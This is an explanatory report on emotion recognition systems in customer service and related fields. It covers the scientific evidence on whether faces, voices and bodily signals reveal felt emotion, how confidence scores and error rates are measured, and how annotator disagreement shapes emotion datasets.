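# Emotion recognition in customer service, health and education: how AI systems misread emotion and what assurance they need

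## What emotion recognition systems do and where they are used

An emotion recognition system is software that infers a person's emotions from their face, voice, written words, behaviour, or bodily signals such as heart rate. Companies sell these systems for customer service, health care, education, workplaces and security. Researchers call the wider field affective computing. Sellers often prefer the term "sentiment analysis", especially for products that only sort positive from negative.

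Microsoft's customer service software, Dynamics 365, can route customers according to the sentiment of their messages. When a customer types a message such as "I am frustrated", the software scores the words from 0 to 100 and places the result on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive. A rule written by the company's administrator then sends the customer to a particular queue. Microsoft's *Use sentiment prediction-based model in work classification (preview)* describes these steps and warns that the feature is a preview and not meant for production use. In Microsoft's example, a coffee company routes its unhappy customers to the agents who handle them best. A customer whom the software misreads may end up in the wrong queue.

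### From signal to action

In an emotion recognition system, a microphone, camera, sensor or text box first captures a signal. Software reduces the signal to features, measurable properties such as the pitch of a voice or the position of the eyebrows. A model, a mathematical function that developers have fitted to examples with emotion labels, turns the features into a score or a label. A person or another program then acts on that output, for example by placing a customer's message in a queue. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission from an American privacy group that wants the technology banned, describes the steps before the action in much the same way.

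In *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*, Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani (2026), of the voice software company SoundHound AI, describe a system designed to detect negative emotion while the customer is still on the line. It analyses the audio of what the customer has just said. The useful features are partly verbal (swearing, complaints about the system, repeated requests) and partly acoustic (higher pitch, more volume, strain, sudden changes of speed). The model learned to detect them from 32,040 utterances that a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had labelled negative or non-negative using a guide originally meant for human annotators, who assign emotion labels to examples. The finished system takes about two and a half seconds on an ordinary processor to assign one of the two labels. The call can then go to a human agent, or the automated voice can become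 more sympathetic.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the last step, and a small setting there can undermine good work at earlier steps. In Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre service, a manager can write a rule that creates a task, sends an email or triggers another program when a customer's sentiment stays negative for a set time. According to AWS's *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website*, the rule treats any contact without sentiment data as neutral, so no sentiment alert goes out for a furious customer whose call the software never scored.

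### Four kinds of input and two kinds of output

Most systems use video, voice, text or bodily signals, alone or in combination. Video systems usually analyse the face, though some use posture or gait. Voice systems use pitch, loudness, pace and strain, often together with the words spoken. Text systems detect words and phrases that suggest emotion or process the message as a whole. Systems that use bodily signals measure heart rate, breathing, skin temperature or pupil size, often through a wearable device.

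The choice of input limits what a model can detect. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied recorded calls between eye patients and an automated clinical phone agent in *Does the Voice Matter?*. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", to similar questions. Listeners heard frustration in only one of the answers, a difference that a transcript can't show. The problem was common because many answers were short. Across 30 calls, language models working from transcripts flagged only 3 or 4 of the 39 one-word replies that listeners had marked as frustrated. Audio preserves tone, but it helped only some of the models, and only when they were instructed to pay attention to how the patient spoke.

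*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) distinguishes two designs by their output. A categorical system picks from a list of named emotions such as anger, sadness and joy. A dimensional system places the person on continuous scales, most often valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). Anger and delight differ greatly in valence but have similar arousal. This overlap appears in AWS's suggestion that speech above about 70 decibels may go with "excitement or anger".

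Deployers who want an emotion category sometimes get one by setting a threshold on a dimension such as arousal, which can work poorly. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani took an existing arousal model and classified every utterance that scored above 0.5 as negative. On their own production calls, this worked about as well as anything else they tested. On dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, it flagged 93% of the angry and disgusted lines but also 76% of all the others, presumably because happy sitcom characters speak loudly too.

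The usual list of categories comes from psychology. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces how the American psychologist Paul Ekman's research passed into computing. In a 1969 study, Ekman and colleagues selected photographs from some 3,000 posed expressions and asked people in several countries to match each one to happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust or sadness. A photograph with one label from a short list was already in the form that machine learning requires. By the end of the 1970s, Ekman and Wallace Friesen had also broken facial movement down into 44 observable units. Ekman estimated in 1992 that coding one minute of video by hand took an hour, after about 100 hours of training. The estimate appeared in the report of a meeting with computer scientists, who thought neural networks might do the coding instead. One of the computer scientists who contributed, Alex Pentland, supervised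 the doctorate of Rosalind Picard, whose 1997 book *Affective Computing* gave the field its name.

### What the percentages mean

In 2005 researchers at the University of Amsterdam ran a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* through software built on Ekman's six categories. The output was 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, with less than 1% neutral and no surprise. The Seattle Times' *"Mona Lisa" smile is no mystery, scientists discover* (2005) reported that the researchers meant it as a fun demonstration and knew the result was unscientific. Their software could not register subtle emotions, and it needed a neutral picture of the same person for comparison. The lead researcher, Nicu Sebe, had no such picture, so he blended the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry into a stand-in, and a different ten might well have changed the figures.

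Sebe told the Independent's science editor, Connor (2005), in *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'*, that people show a blend of emotions. On that reading, "83% happy" is the proportion of happiness in a mixture, with disgust as a minor ingredient. The figure could also be read as an 83% chance that the sitter was happy, which is a different claim. It can be certain that a person is entirely happy, or certain that they are a little disgusted, and one row of percentages cannot express both the mixture and the doubt about it.

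Figures that developers intend as probabilities may not behave like probabilities. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each category and then rescale the scores exponentially so that they add up to 100%. If the *Mona Lisa* figures came from such a step, doubling the raw scores would turn 83, 9, 6 and 2 into roughly 98, 1, 1 and 0, and halving them would give 57, 19, 15 and 9. The ranking would stay the same, but the apparent confidence would change. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that some common methods systematically distort confidence. For example, naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent of each other, pushes its estimates toward 0% or 100%.

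A percentage is a usable probability only if it matches how often the system is right. To check this, testers would have to collect many faces that the software scores as 83% happy and see whether about 83 in 100 of those people were happy. Nobody can check whether a sitter from the sixteenth century was happy. The score also depends on the categories the software was given, since it had to divide 100 points among them and had no category for someone posing for a painter. The same program scored the figure in Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as more surprised than frightened, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What if your laptop knew how you felt?*.

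### Felt emotion, perceived emotion and other states

"Happy" can refer to felt or perceived emotion. Felt emotion is what the person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Perceived emotion is what observers judge the person to be feeling. The two often differ. People look calm while angry to keep the peace, as EPIC points out, and shop staff smile because the job requires it. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone grinned. An employee in a bad mood could still get in by grinning.

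Most training labels record perceived emotion because it is easy to collect from recordings. Michael and colleagues, for example, used frustration labels assigned by three listeners, and later by one, rather than by the patients. A model that reproduced such labels perfectly would recognise frustration as well as the listeners did, but would also repeat any mistakes they made about what the patients felt. Psychologists have long disputed how closely outward signs match feelings.

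Physical states and mental disorders are easy to confuse with emotions. Pain and fatigue are physical states, but they can show in the face as emotions do, so a model with no category for pain may label a wincing patient "angry" or "disgusted". Depression is a disorder that clinicians diagnose from a pattern of symptoms lasting at least two weeks, including low mood, loss of interest and disturbed sleep. A sad voice on one call is weak evidence of depression, and a person with depression may laugh on the next. Software that detects sadness, however accurately, is therefore not screening for depression.

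### How to count the errors

Suppose that 100 people phone a company and 10 of them are angry. The software flags 12 callers, and 6 of those are angry.

| | Angry | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 84 |

The base rate is how common the state is among the people assessed, here 10%. A false alarm is a report of a state that is absent, and there are 6. A miss is a failure to report a state that is present, and there are 4. Accuracy is the share of all callers the software classifies correctly, here 90 in 100. Precision is the share of flagged callers who are angry, 6 in 12 or 50%. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of angry callers the software flags, 6 in 10 or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other callers it does not flag, 84 in 90 or 93%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.55,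 and falls toward zero if either of them does.

Software that never flagged anyone would also be 90% accurate on these callers. Michael and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 77% for the software in the example and 50% for software that never flags anyone.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and test sets often have an artificial one. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani found clear negative emotion in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled calls. To get enough examples, they searched for calls likely to contain it, and about 35% of the utterances in their most realistic test set are negative. On that set, the model they recommend for live use had a recall of 49%, a specificity of 86% and a precision of 67%. If recall and specificity stayed the same on a phone line where 1% of utterances are negative, then out of 10,000 utterances the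 model would catch 49 of the 100 negative ones and raise 1,386 false alarms. Its precision would be about 3%.

### What is on sale in 2026

These products are easiest to find in call-centre software. Webex shows supervisors a sentiment score for each completed interaction, and Vonage's *5 Ways to Use Sentiment Analysis in Contact Centers* recommends routing unhappy customers to agents who are good at calming people. Microsoft also scores emails and whole cases so that staff can decide which to answer first. AWS suggests that companies try to sell more to customers when they detect positive sentiment.

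A newer group of products responds to emotion without displaying a score. Hume AI sells a voice interface that detects emotional expression in the voice and adapts its own speech. Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026) used it to play a bank's assistant in an experiment with 394 people. General-purpose assistants now do something similar. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists a feature, Affective Dialog, that responds to users' emotional expressions. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling*, the model can adjust its tone to the user's emotions. Text chatbots also respond to emotion when they answer a distressed message more gently than a cheerful one.

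These assistants are harder to test than a call-centre dashboard because they don't display a score. A tester has to infer from the reply which emotion the model attributed to the user before counting false alarms and misses. The models also change quickly. Google Cloud plans to retire the Gemini model with Affective Dialog from its enterprise platform on 13 December 2026, a year and a day after its release, so a buyer who finds a test result should check that the tested model is still the one on sale.

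## How far faces, voices and bodies reveal what a person feels

Software that infers anger from a scowl assumes that scowling and feeling angry are linked. Psychologists test such links for reliability, specificity and generality. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, and the more often they do, the weaker a scowl is as evidence of anger. The link is general if it holds across different people and settings. It might hold among American students in a laboratory but fail among customers in a Japanese shop.

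These properties limit what software can do, however well its makers build it. If 30% of angry people scowl, a program that detects every scowl will still miss the other 70% unless it can detect some other sign of their anger.

### What angry people do with their faces

The Association for Psychological Science commissioned five scientists from different theoretical camps to review the evidence, and they spent two years on more than 1,000 studies, according to the association's *Members in the Media*. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad more often than would be expected by chance. But facial expressions varied widely across cultures, across situations, and among people in the same situation. The same expression could also accompany several emotions, or none. The reviewers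 also found that researchers had not documented the effects of context and culture well enough.

The review separates studies of what people's faces do during an emotion from studies of what observers infer from a face. Much of the older evidence is about observers. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered about 100 studies and 22,000 participants in 20 countries. Participants labelled photographs of posed scowls as anger more often than chance would predict. This is good evidence of how people label scowls, but it doesn't show how often angry people scowl.

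*Do emotions result in their predicted facial expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes. The average correlation between emotion and expression was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 10%.

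Witkower, Rule and Tracy published a reply in 2023 titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. Part of the disagreement is over the word "reliably". A correlation of 0.31 is clearly above zero, which is enough to show that faces and feelings are connected. But to diagnose anger from a face, the predicted expression would need to turn up far more often than 22% of the time.

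The 22% covers several emotions, so it isn't the rate at which angry people scowl. Published figures for that rate run from about 25% to 35%, which is weak reliability on the scale the 2019 reviewers adopted. On that scale, which basic emotion researchers had suggested for studies of observers, 20 to 39% is weak, 40 to 69% is moderate and 70% or more is strong.

### Actors with a script

Many experiments invite a stereotype by asking untrained people to show the face they would make if, for example, someone had insulted them and they were angry. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, instead used 604 published photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

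A group of 839 people read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. Three experts then coded the actors' facial movements by hand, because automated coding software had systematically miscoded certain movements. The researchers scored each face against the textbook expression for its scenario by doubling the number of shared movements and dividing by the total number of movements in both. For example, a face with three movements and a textbook expression with five, two of them shared, would score 4/8, or 0.5.

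Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. Anger did not, although it had the most scenarios, at 128. The researchers also had an algorithm group the scenarios by their emotion ratings, without presetting the 13 categories, and chose the grouping whose faces matched best. In 34 groups, the faces were at least moderately consistent. The faces in one of these resembled the textbook expression for fear, and those in another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. The faces in a third were smiling, but the scenarios in that group evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

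Actors' photographs are only indirect evidence of what people feel. An actor may avoid the obvious face because it looks like bad acting, and a still picture omits movement that might have made the expression clear. The study is better evidence against the textbook expressions, because actors, whose job is to make anger believable, often do so without the textbook angry face.

### Hidden expressions or no fixed expression

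Basic emotion theorists, who follow Ekman, explain the variation by proposing that each basic emotion has a typical expression, or prototype, which other processes modify. Display rules are social norms about who may show which emotions to whom. Regulation is a person's own effort to control an expression, as when an angry shop assistant keeps smiling. Cultures may also have "dialects", or local variants, of expression. On this account, a scowl can be a natural sign of anger even if angry people often suppress it.

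Constructionists, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, think emotions have no prototypical facial expressions. They treat anger as a category of varied episodes in which people make whatever face suits the situation. Someone trying to overcome an obstacle may do better by scowling at one opponent and laughing at another, and on this view both faces express anger equally.

The theories differ about what better technology could achieve. A more sensitive system might detect traces of a prototype that someone is suppressing, but not if the prototype doesn't exist. Both theories still predict that a system that reads only the visible smile will make the same mistake with the angry shop assistant. As Barrett and colleagues note, the leading basic emotion theorists Keltner and Cordaro also accepted in 2017 that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every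 experience of an emotion.

### What 45,231 reactions revealed

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence that faces express emotion. The researchers came from several universities, Google Research and Hume AI, which sells the emotion-sensing voice interface. Participants watched short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes while a webcam recorded their faces. After each video, most of them chose from 34 emotions and rated the intensity of each one they chose from 1 to 100. The researchers collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos from 1,332 people who took the survey in English and 61 who took it in Japanese.

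The researchers summarised each reaction in 102 numbers. Human observers, who did not know what the person was watching, supplied 42 by labelling two-second clips with emotion words. A neural network trained on other observers' labels supplied the remaining 60. The main analysis therefore tests whether perceived emotion predicts the emotion people report feeling. Afterwards, the researchers used a separate network that measured facial movements to find which movements went with which feelings.

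Reported feelings varied along 21 dimensions that appeared in both languages, and faces predicted at least 12 of them. This is many more than Ekman's six emotions. However, sadness and anger merged into a single dimension, as did fear and anxiety, and joy and relief. A company may therefore struggle to tell angry customers from sad ones by their faces.

The comparison between countries supports the idea of display rules. When the researchers fitted a model to American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.01 with what Japanese viewers felt. When they rescaled the expressions to compare each face with others from the same country, the correlation rose to 0.67. Amusement, joy and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European faces. The movements seem to have had much the same meaning in both places, but the Japanese participants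 showed them more faintly. The Japanese sample was small, at 61 people, and a deployer would need data from the population it serves to make the same correction.

The study probably overstates how much a person's face reveals about what they feel. In a pilot, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told later participants to use their faces expressively. Customers, patients and pupils receive no such instruction. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have made the faces they thought they should make.

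### Why good averages can go with poor individual readings

Cowen and colleagues used faces to predict the average feeling that each video evoked, once from a single viewer's face per video and once from the average of many faces. The percentages below are converted from their correlations, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Each percentage is how often predictions from the faces would correctly identify which of two videos evokes more of a given emotion. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

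| | One viewer's face | Many viewers' faces, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| United States, correlation | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| United States, right choice | 58% | 75% |
| Japan, correlation | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Japan, right choice | 54% | 80% |

The correlation is lower for one face than for a group because people react differently to the same event. One viewer laughs aloud at a practical joke, another barely smiles and a third feels sorry for the victim. A single American's face captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression. By the researchers' formula, ten faces would capture about 63% and fifty about 89%, because individual differences average out. Multiplying the group correlation of 0.70 by the square root of 14.5% (0.38) gives 0.27, almost exactly the correlation for one face.

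So the high correlations and the low reliability in the meta-analysis are compatible. A film studio that wants to know which of two scenes amuses audiences more can average the responses of a hundred viewers. A call centre dealing with one caller, or a teacher looking at one bored-looking pupil, has no group to average over. Barrett (2017) compared statistical summaries of anger with the average American family of 3.14 people, a size that no real family has.

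One result does support reading individual people's feelings from their faces. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's faces with their reports of their own feelings, about 70% of what the faces explained in those reports was specific to the person and not shared with others who saw the same video. A person's face therefore contains some information about their feelings beyond what the situation suggests. The researchers could not determine how much, because they did not know how consistently people report their feelings.

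### The limits of asking people

Self-report is the usual measure of felt emotion, but it can be inconsistent. A person who rates their amusement at 60 today might rate the same amusement at 45 tomorrow. Testers can't easily check this by repeating the video, since people may remember their first answer and the joke is no longer new. Such inconsistency lowers the correlation between face and report even if the face reflects the feeling perfectly, so it may explain some of the poor results for individuals.

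The wording of the question matters too. In Cowen and colleagues' data, English and Japanese ratings of specific emotions such as sadness and fear agreed closely across the videos, many with correlations above 0.9. The correlation was 0.74 for valence, or pleasantness, and about zero for arousal. Either the same videos excited the two groups differently or the groups understood the scale differently. In both cases, a system trained on arousal ratings from one country would have trouble in the other. Ryan Sangbaek Kim reports a similar problem with text in *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), published by Research Communities by Springer Nature, where some conclusions drawn from 351,734 narratives did not hold when emotion was measured differently.

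People may also give false answers. An employee whose manager asks about stress has reasons to say all is well, and a developer who uses such answers as labels will train the system to reproduce them. Self-report is still the most direct evidence available of what someone feels, and its faults don't make an observer's guess a better measure. They are a reason to ask more than once and in private.

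### Voices and bodily signals

Listeners can distinguish many emotions in speech and in sounds such as laughs and sighs, but they may agree on an emotion that the speaker does not feel. A customer with a naturally strained voice, for example, may sound angry to everyone on the call. Illness can also alter a voice or a face.

Bodily signals attract developers because they are harder to fake. *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018) is a meta-analysis of 202 studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other involuntary functions. Many of the measures rose when experimenters induced an emotion, but the pattern of changes varied considerably within each emotion and did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. A racing heart is a fairly good sign of arousal, but the person may be angry, afraid, delighted or physically active.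 Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, also reflects arousal better than pleasantness, so a wristband that records these signals is more useful for detecting arousal than for identifying its cause.

### What context adds

People rarely judge a face without knowing whether the person is at work or at home, who else is present and what has just happened. In *Context reconsidered* (2022), Barrett describes a woman with her mouth wide open, whom an observer would take to be terrified, and argues that the meaning of any one signal depends on the others around it. Le Mau and colleagues tested this by showing 842 people their actors' faces alone and another 845 people the faces with their scenarios. The emotions people inferred changed with the context.

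Developers can add context to a system, such as the words of a call and the customer's order history. This may well improve its guesses, but they then depend less on the voice or face. If software predicts anger because a parcel is three weeks late, it is relying mostly on the delay, and the company could have apologised for that without analysing anyone's voice. Testers can check how much the voice or face contributes by removing it from the input and measuring how much accuracy falls. Context can also mislead, since some customers don't mind waiting and a system that relies heavily on order history will still label them angry.

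### Whether machine learning can settle the dispute

In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen attributed the long dispute to studies that were often too small and constrained to decide between rival theorists, who interpreted the same results in radically different ways. On this view, larger and more open-ended studies with machine learning should help. Barrett and Theriault think the camps have a more basic disagreement about whether a word like "anger" names a natural type or a loose human grouping, and that each side designs studies to suit its answer.

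Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, warn that machine learning studies of emotion can be circular, because researchers who train a classifier on emotion labels have already assumed that the labels refer to objective categories. A classifier can learn to separate weeds from flowers very accurately, but its success would teach botanists little because "weed" is a gardener's category. High accuracy on the label "anger" likewise shows that examples with that label differ in some way from the others, but it can't establish that anger has a natural signature.

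In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from a study that had matched brain patterns to group-averaged ratings of 34 emotions, this time making fewer assumptions about how the data would vary. The original matches did not reappear, and brain patterns differed significantly between individuals. In late 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued more generally in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that machine learning studies of emotion tend to reproduce the assumptions researchers build into them. Northeastern Global News presented Barrett's analysis as an explanation of why AI has not ended a century of debate. At a symposium in 2026, four researchers with sophisticated machine learning tools gave different answers to the question of whether emotions have locations in the brain (Varma, 2026, *Down the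 Rashomon Hole*).

The criticism applies in part to Cowen's study of faces, because participants chose from a fixed list of emotion words and observers also described the faces in emotion words. But these assumptions did not determine the result, since the 34 categories reduced to 21 dimensions in people's reports and 12 in their faces. The researchers also rejected the idea that a facial movement can diagnose an emotion. Barrett co-authored nearly all the critical studies cited here, and Hume AI has a commercial interest in the favourable one. Neither camp has shown that a person's face reliably reveals what that person feels, so their practical disagreement is smaller than their theories suggest.

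### Microsoft's withdrawal

In 2018 Microsoft was selling software that scored faces for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The company's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett and colleagues quote this description as an example of the common view.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its face analysis service. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave three reasons: scientists do not agree on a definition of emotion, inferences may not carry over between uses, regions and demographic groups, and the capability heightens privacy concerns. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes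 the surroundings to blind people. The withdrawal applied to faces, and Microsoft still offers sentiment scoring for customers' written messages.

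## How emotion labels are made and why annotators disagree

Developers train and test emotion recognition systems on examples labelled by human annotators, who often disagree. How much they disagree depends partly on the examples, but also on which emotions the developers offer as labels, what instructions they give, how much context they show, how many annotators they hire and how they combine the answers.

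### How a comment gets its label

GoEmotions is a set of 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) wanted its categories to cover the emotions in the comments and those psychologists had identified in video and speech, without including so many near-synonyms that annotators would struggle. In a pilot, annotators could suggest missing emotions. The final list had 27 emotions plus "neutral", and still included similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, or sadness and grief.

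Annotators were asked which emotions the writer was expressing, so the labels record perceived emotion. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about. If they weren't certain of any, they were told to choose neutral. A neutral label can therefore mean that a comment expressed no emotion or that the annotator couldn't tell which emotion it expressed.

Annotators could not see who wrote each comment or which forum it came from. Someone who reads only "Great, thanks a lot" can hardly tell whether the writer is grateful or furious. All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India, whereas Reddit's users, as the researchers acknowledge, tend to be young men.

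Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of them chose the same emotion. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness.

A small panel can make an ambiguous comment look clear. If 60% of people would call a comment angry, all three annotators on a panel will choose anger about 22% of the time. Some speech datasets use larger panels. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), at least five people label each clip in MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast recordings. Each person chooses a main emotion from nine options, including "other", and secondary emotions from a list of 17.

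### What happens to clips without a majority

Most developers then reduce the answers to a hard label, one emotion per example. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) defines the two usual methods. The majority rule picks the emotion with more than half the votes, while the plurality rule picks the one with more votes than any other. If no emotion qualifies, speech researchers have commonly dropped the clip. One clip from IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations, received two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. All the votes were for negative emotions, but the clip was dropped because frustration and anger tied.

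Chou calculated how many clips each rule removes when annotators choose a main emotion:

| Speech collection | Dropped under majority rule | Dropped under plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9% | 5% |
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 25% |
| CREMA-D | 36% | 9% |
| MSP-Podcast | 45% | 20% |

Developers usually drop clips without a majority emotion from the test as well as the training data, which makes the test easier. Across Chou's experiments, models trained on clips with a majority had an average F1 of 0.41 on similar test clips and 0.23 on clips where the leading emotion had only a plurality. The labels may explain some of that drop, since at least half the votes on the plurality clips went to other emotions. Even so, a score from majority-only clips probably overstates how well a model will do on live calls, which include callers whose emotions are hard to judge.

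### Measuring disagreement

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 100 customer messages into "neutral" and "emotional". Each calls 80 of them neutral, and they agree on 70. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said neutral 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and emotional 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could have been:

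(0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The 70% agreement comes mostly from messages that both annotators labelled neutral. They both chose "emotional" for only 5 messages, and chance alone would have produced 4.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and only 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, whose speakers are not acting.

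Kappa describes a whole dataset. For a single example, researchers can calculate the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out. Suppose ten people label two clips. The first gets 6 votes for anger, 2 for sadness and 2 for neutral, and the second gets 10 for anger. The hard label is "anger" both times. To find the entropy, multiply each share of the votes by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

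−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

Entropy here is measured in nats. The second clip has an entropy of 0. The maximum with three emotions is about 1.10, so the first clip's 0.95 is close to the maximum despite its clear majority. Entropy does not depend on which emotions people chose. Six votes for anger, two for frustration and two for disgust would also give 0.95, although a complaints department could treat all ten as the same answer.

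Neither measure can establish that the annotators are right. Öhman and Koufakou (2026) point out in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that people can consistently agree on the wrong label.

### Relabelling four conversation datasets

Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, had new annotators label parts of four datasets used to test emotion recognition in dialogue: MELD and EmoryNLP, which both come from *Friends*; DailyDialog, which contains everyday exchanges between two people; and IEMOCAP. The researchers took 200 utterances from each dataset, drawn from different conversations and covering every emotion on its list. Four annotators gave each utterance one emotion from that list. The researchers then counted the original label as a fifth annotator's answer and averaged Cohen's kappa over every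 pair of annotators.

Average agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. MELD and EmoryNLP both use dialogue from *Friends*, so the large gap between them suggests that the labelling procedure matters a great deal. The MELD annotators had multimodal information, and EmoryNLP's list of emotions includes "peaceful" and "powerful", which are hard to identify in a line of sitcom dialogue.

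At least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases, and most of those cases were neutral, which is what a deployer least needs to detect. Fear, disgust and sadness appeared mainly where three or fewer labels matched. The sample had to include every emotion, so rare emotions and disagreement may be more frequent in it than in ordinary conversation.

The researchers also tested four language models against the original labels of three datasets. The models had no training on these datasets (zero-shot testing), but each saw the preceding conversation. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 among the four models.

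| Emotion | MELD | DailyDialog | EmoryNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70–0.72 | 0.69–0.83 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Joy | 0.54–0.60* | 0.46–0.56 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Anger | 0.43–0.56 | 0.36–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Surprise | 0.37–0.58 | 0.23–0.38 | not on list |
| Sadness | 0.40–0.47 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Disgust | 0.24–0.40 | 0.20–0.28 | not on list |
| Fear | 0.25–0.33 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Peaceful | not on list | not on list | 0.03–0.11 |
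| Powerful | not on list | not on list | 0.05–0.11 |

*Without Qwen-32B, which scored 0.000.

The paper's text lists GPT-3.5 among the models, but its results table names GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen-32B scored zero for joy in MELD but above 0.5 for joy in both other datasets, so a fault in matching its answers to the labels seems more likely than an inability to detect joy. Several of the published averages are also too low for the seven scores they summarise. They equal the total divided by eight or ten, perhaps because the scoring software counted extra labels that the models had invented. The scores for individual emotions are safer to use than the averages.

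Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many apparent model errors reflect ambiguous labels. Eight models scored between 70% and 97% when any emotion chosen by at least one person counted as correct. But this test becomes easier the more people disagree. If five people choose five different emotions from a list of seven, a random guess has a 71% chance of matching one of them. The models also still missed disgust and fear, and 76% to 86% of the predictions on which they agreed were neutral or positive. Ambiguity probably explains some of the errors, but a model that answered "neutral" too often could also do well on this test.

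### Overlapping categories, different boundaries and blanks

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) investigates why agreement is low in three datasets that keep each annotator's answers. For one dataset, three research assistants read Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and then labelled 1,677 short passages, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each.

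Some of the annotators' disagreement came from overlapping categories. The two annotators who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. A hostile passage can express both, so an annotator who chooses anger may barely disagree with one who chooses disgust. The two annotators treated fear and anticipation more like alternatives. When one chose fear, the other was more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but each of them gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict.

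Emotion categories overlap even when annotators have a description of the emotion. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), annotators assigned categories to free-text descriptions of speakers' emotions. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.53 overall and only 0.23 for disgust.

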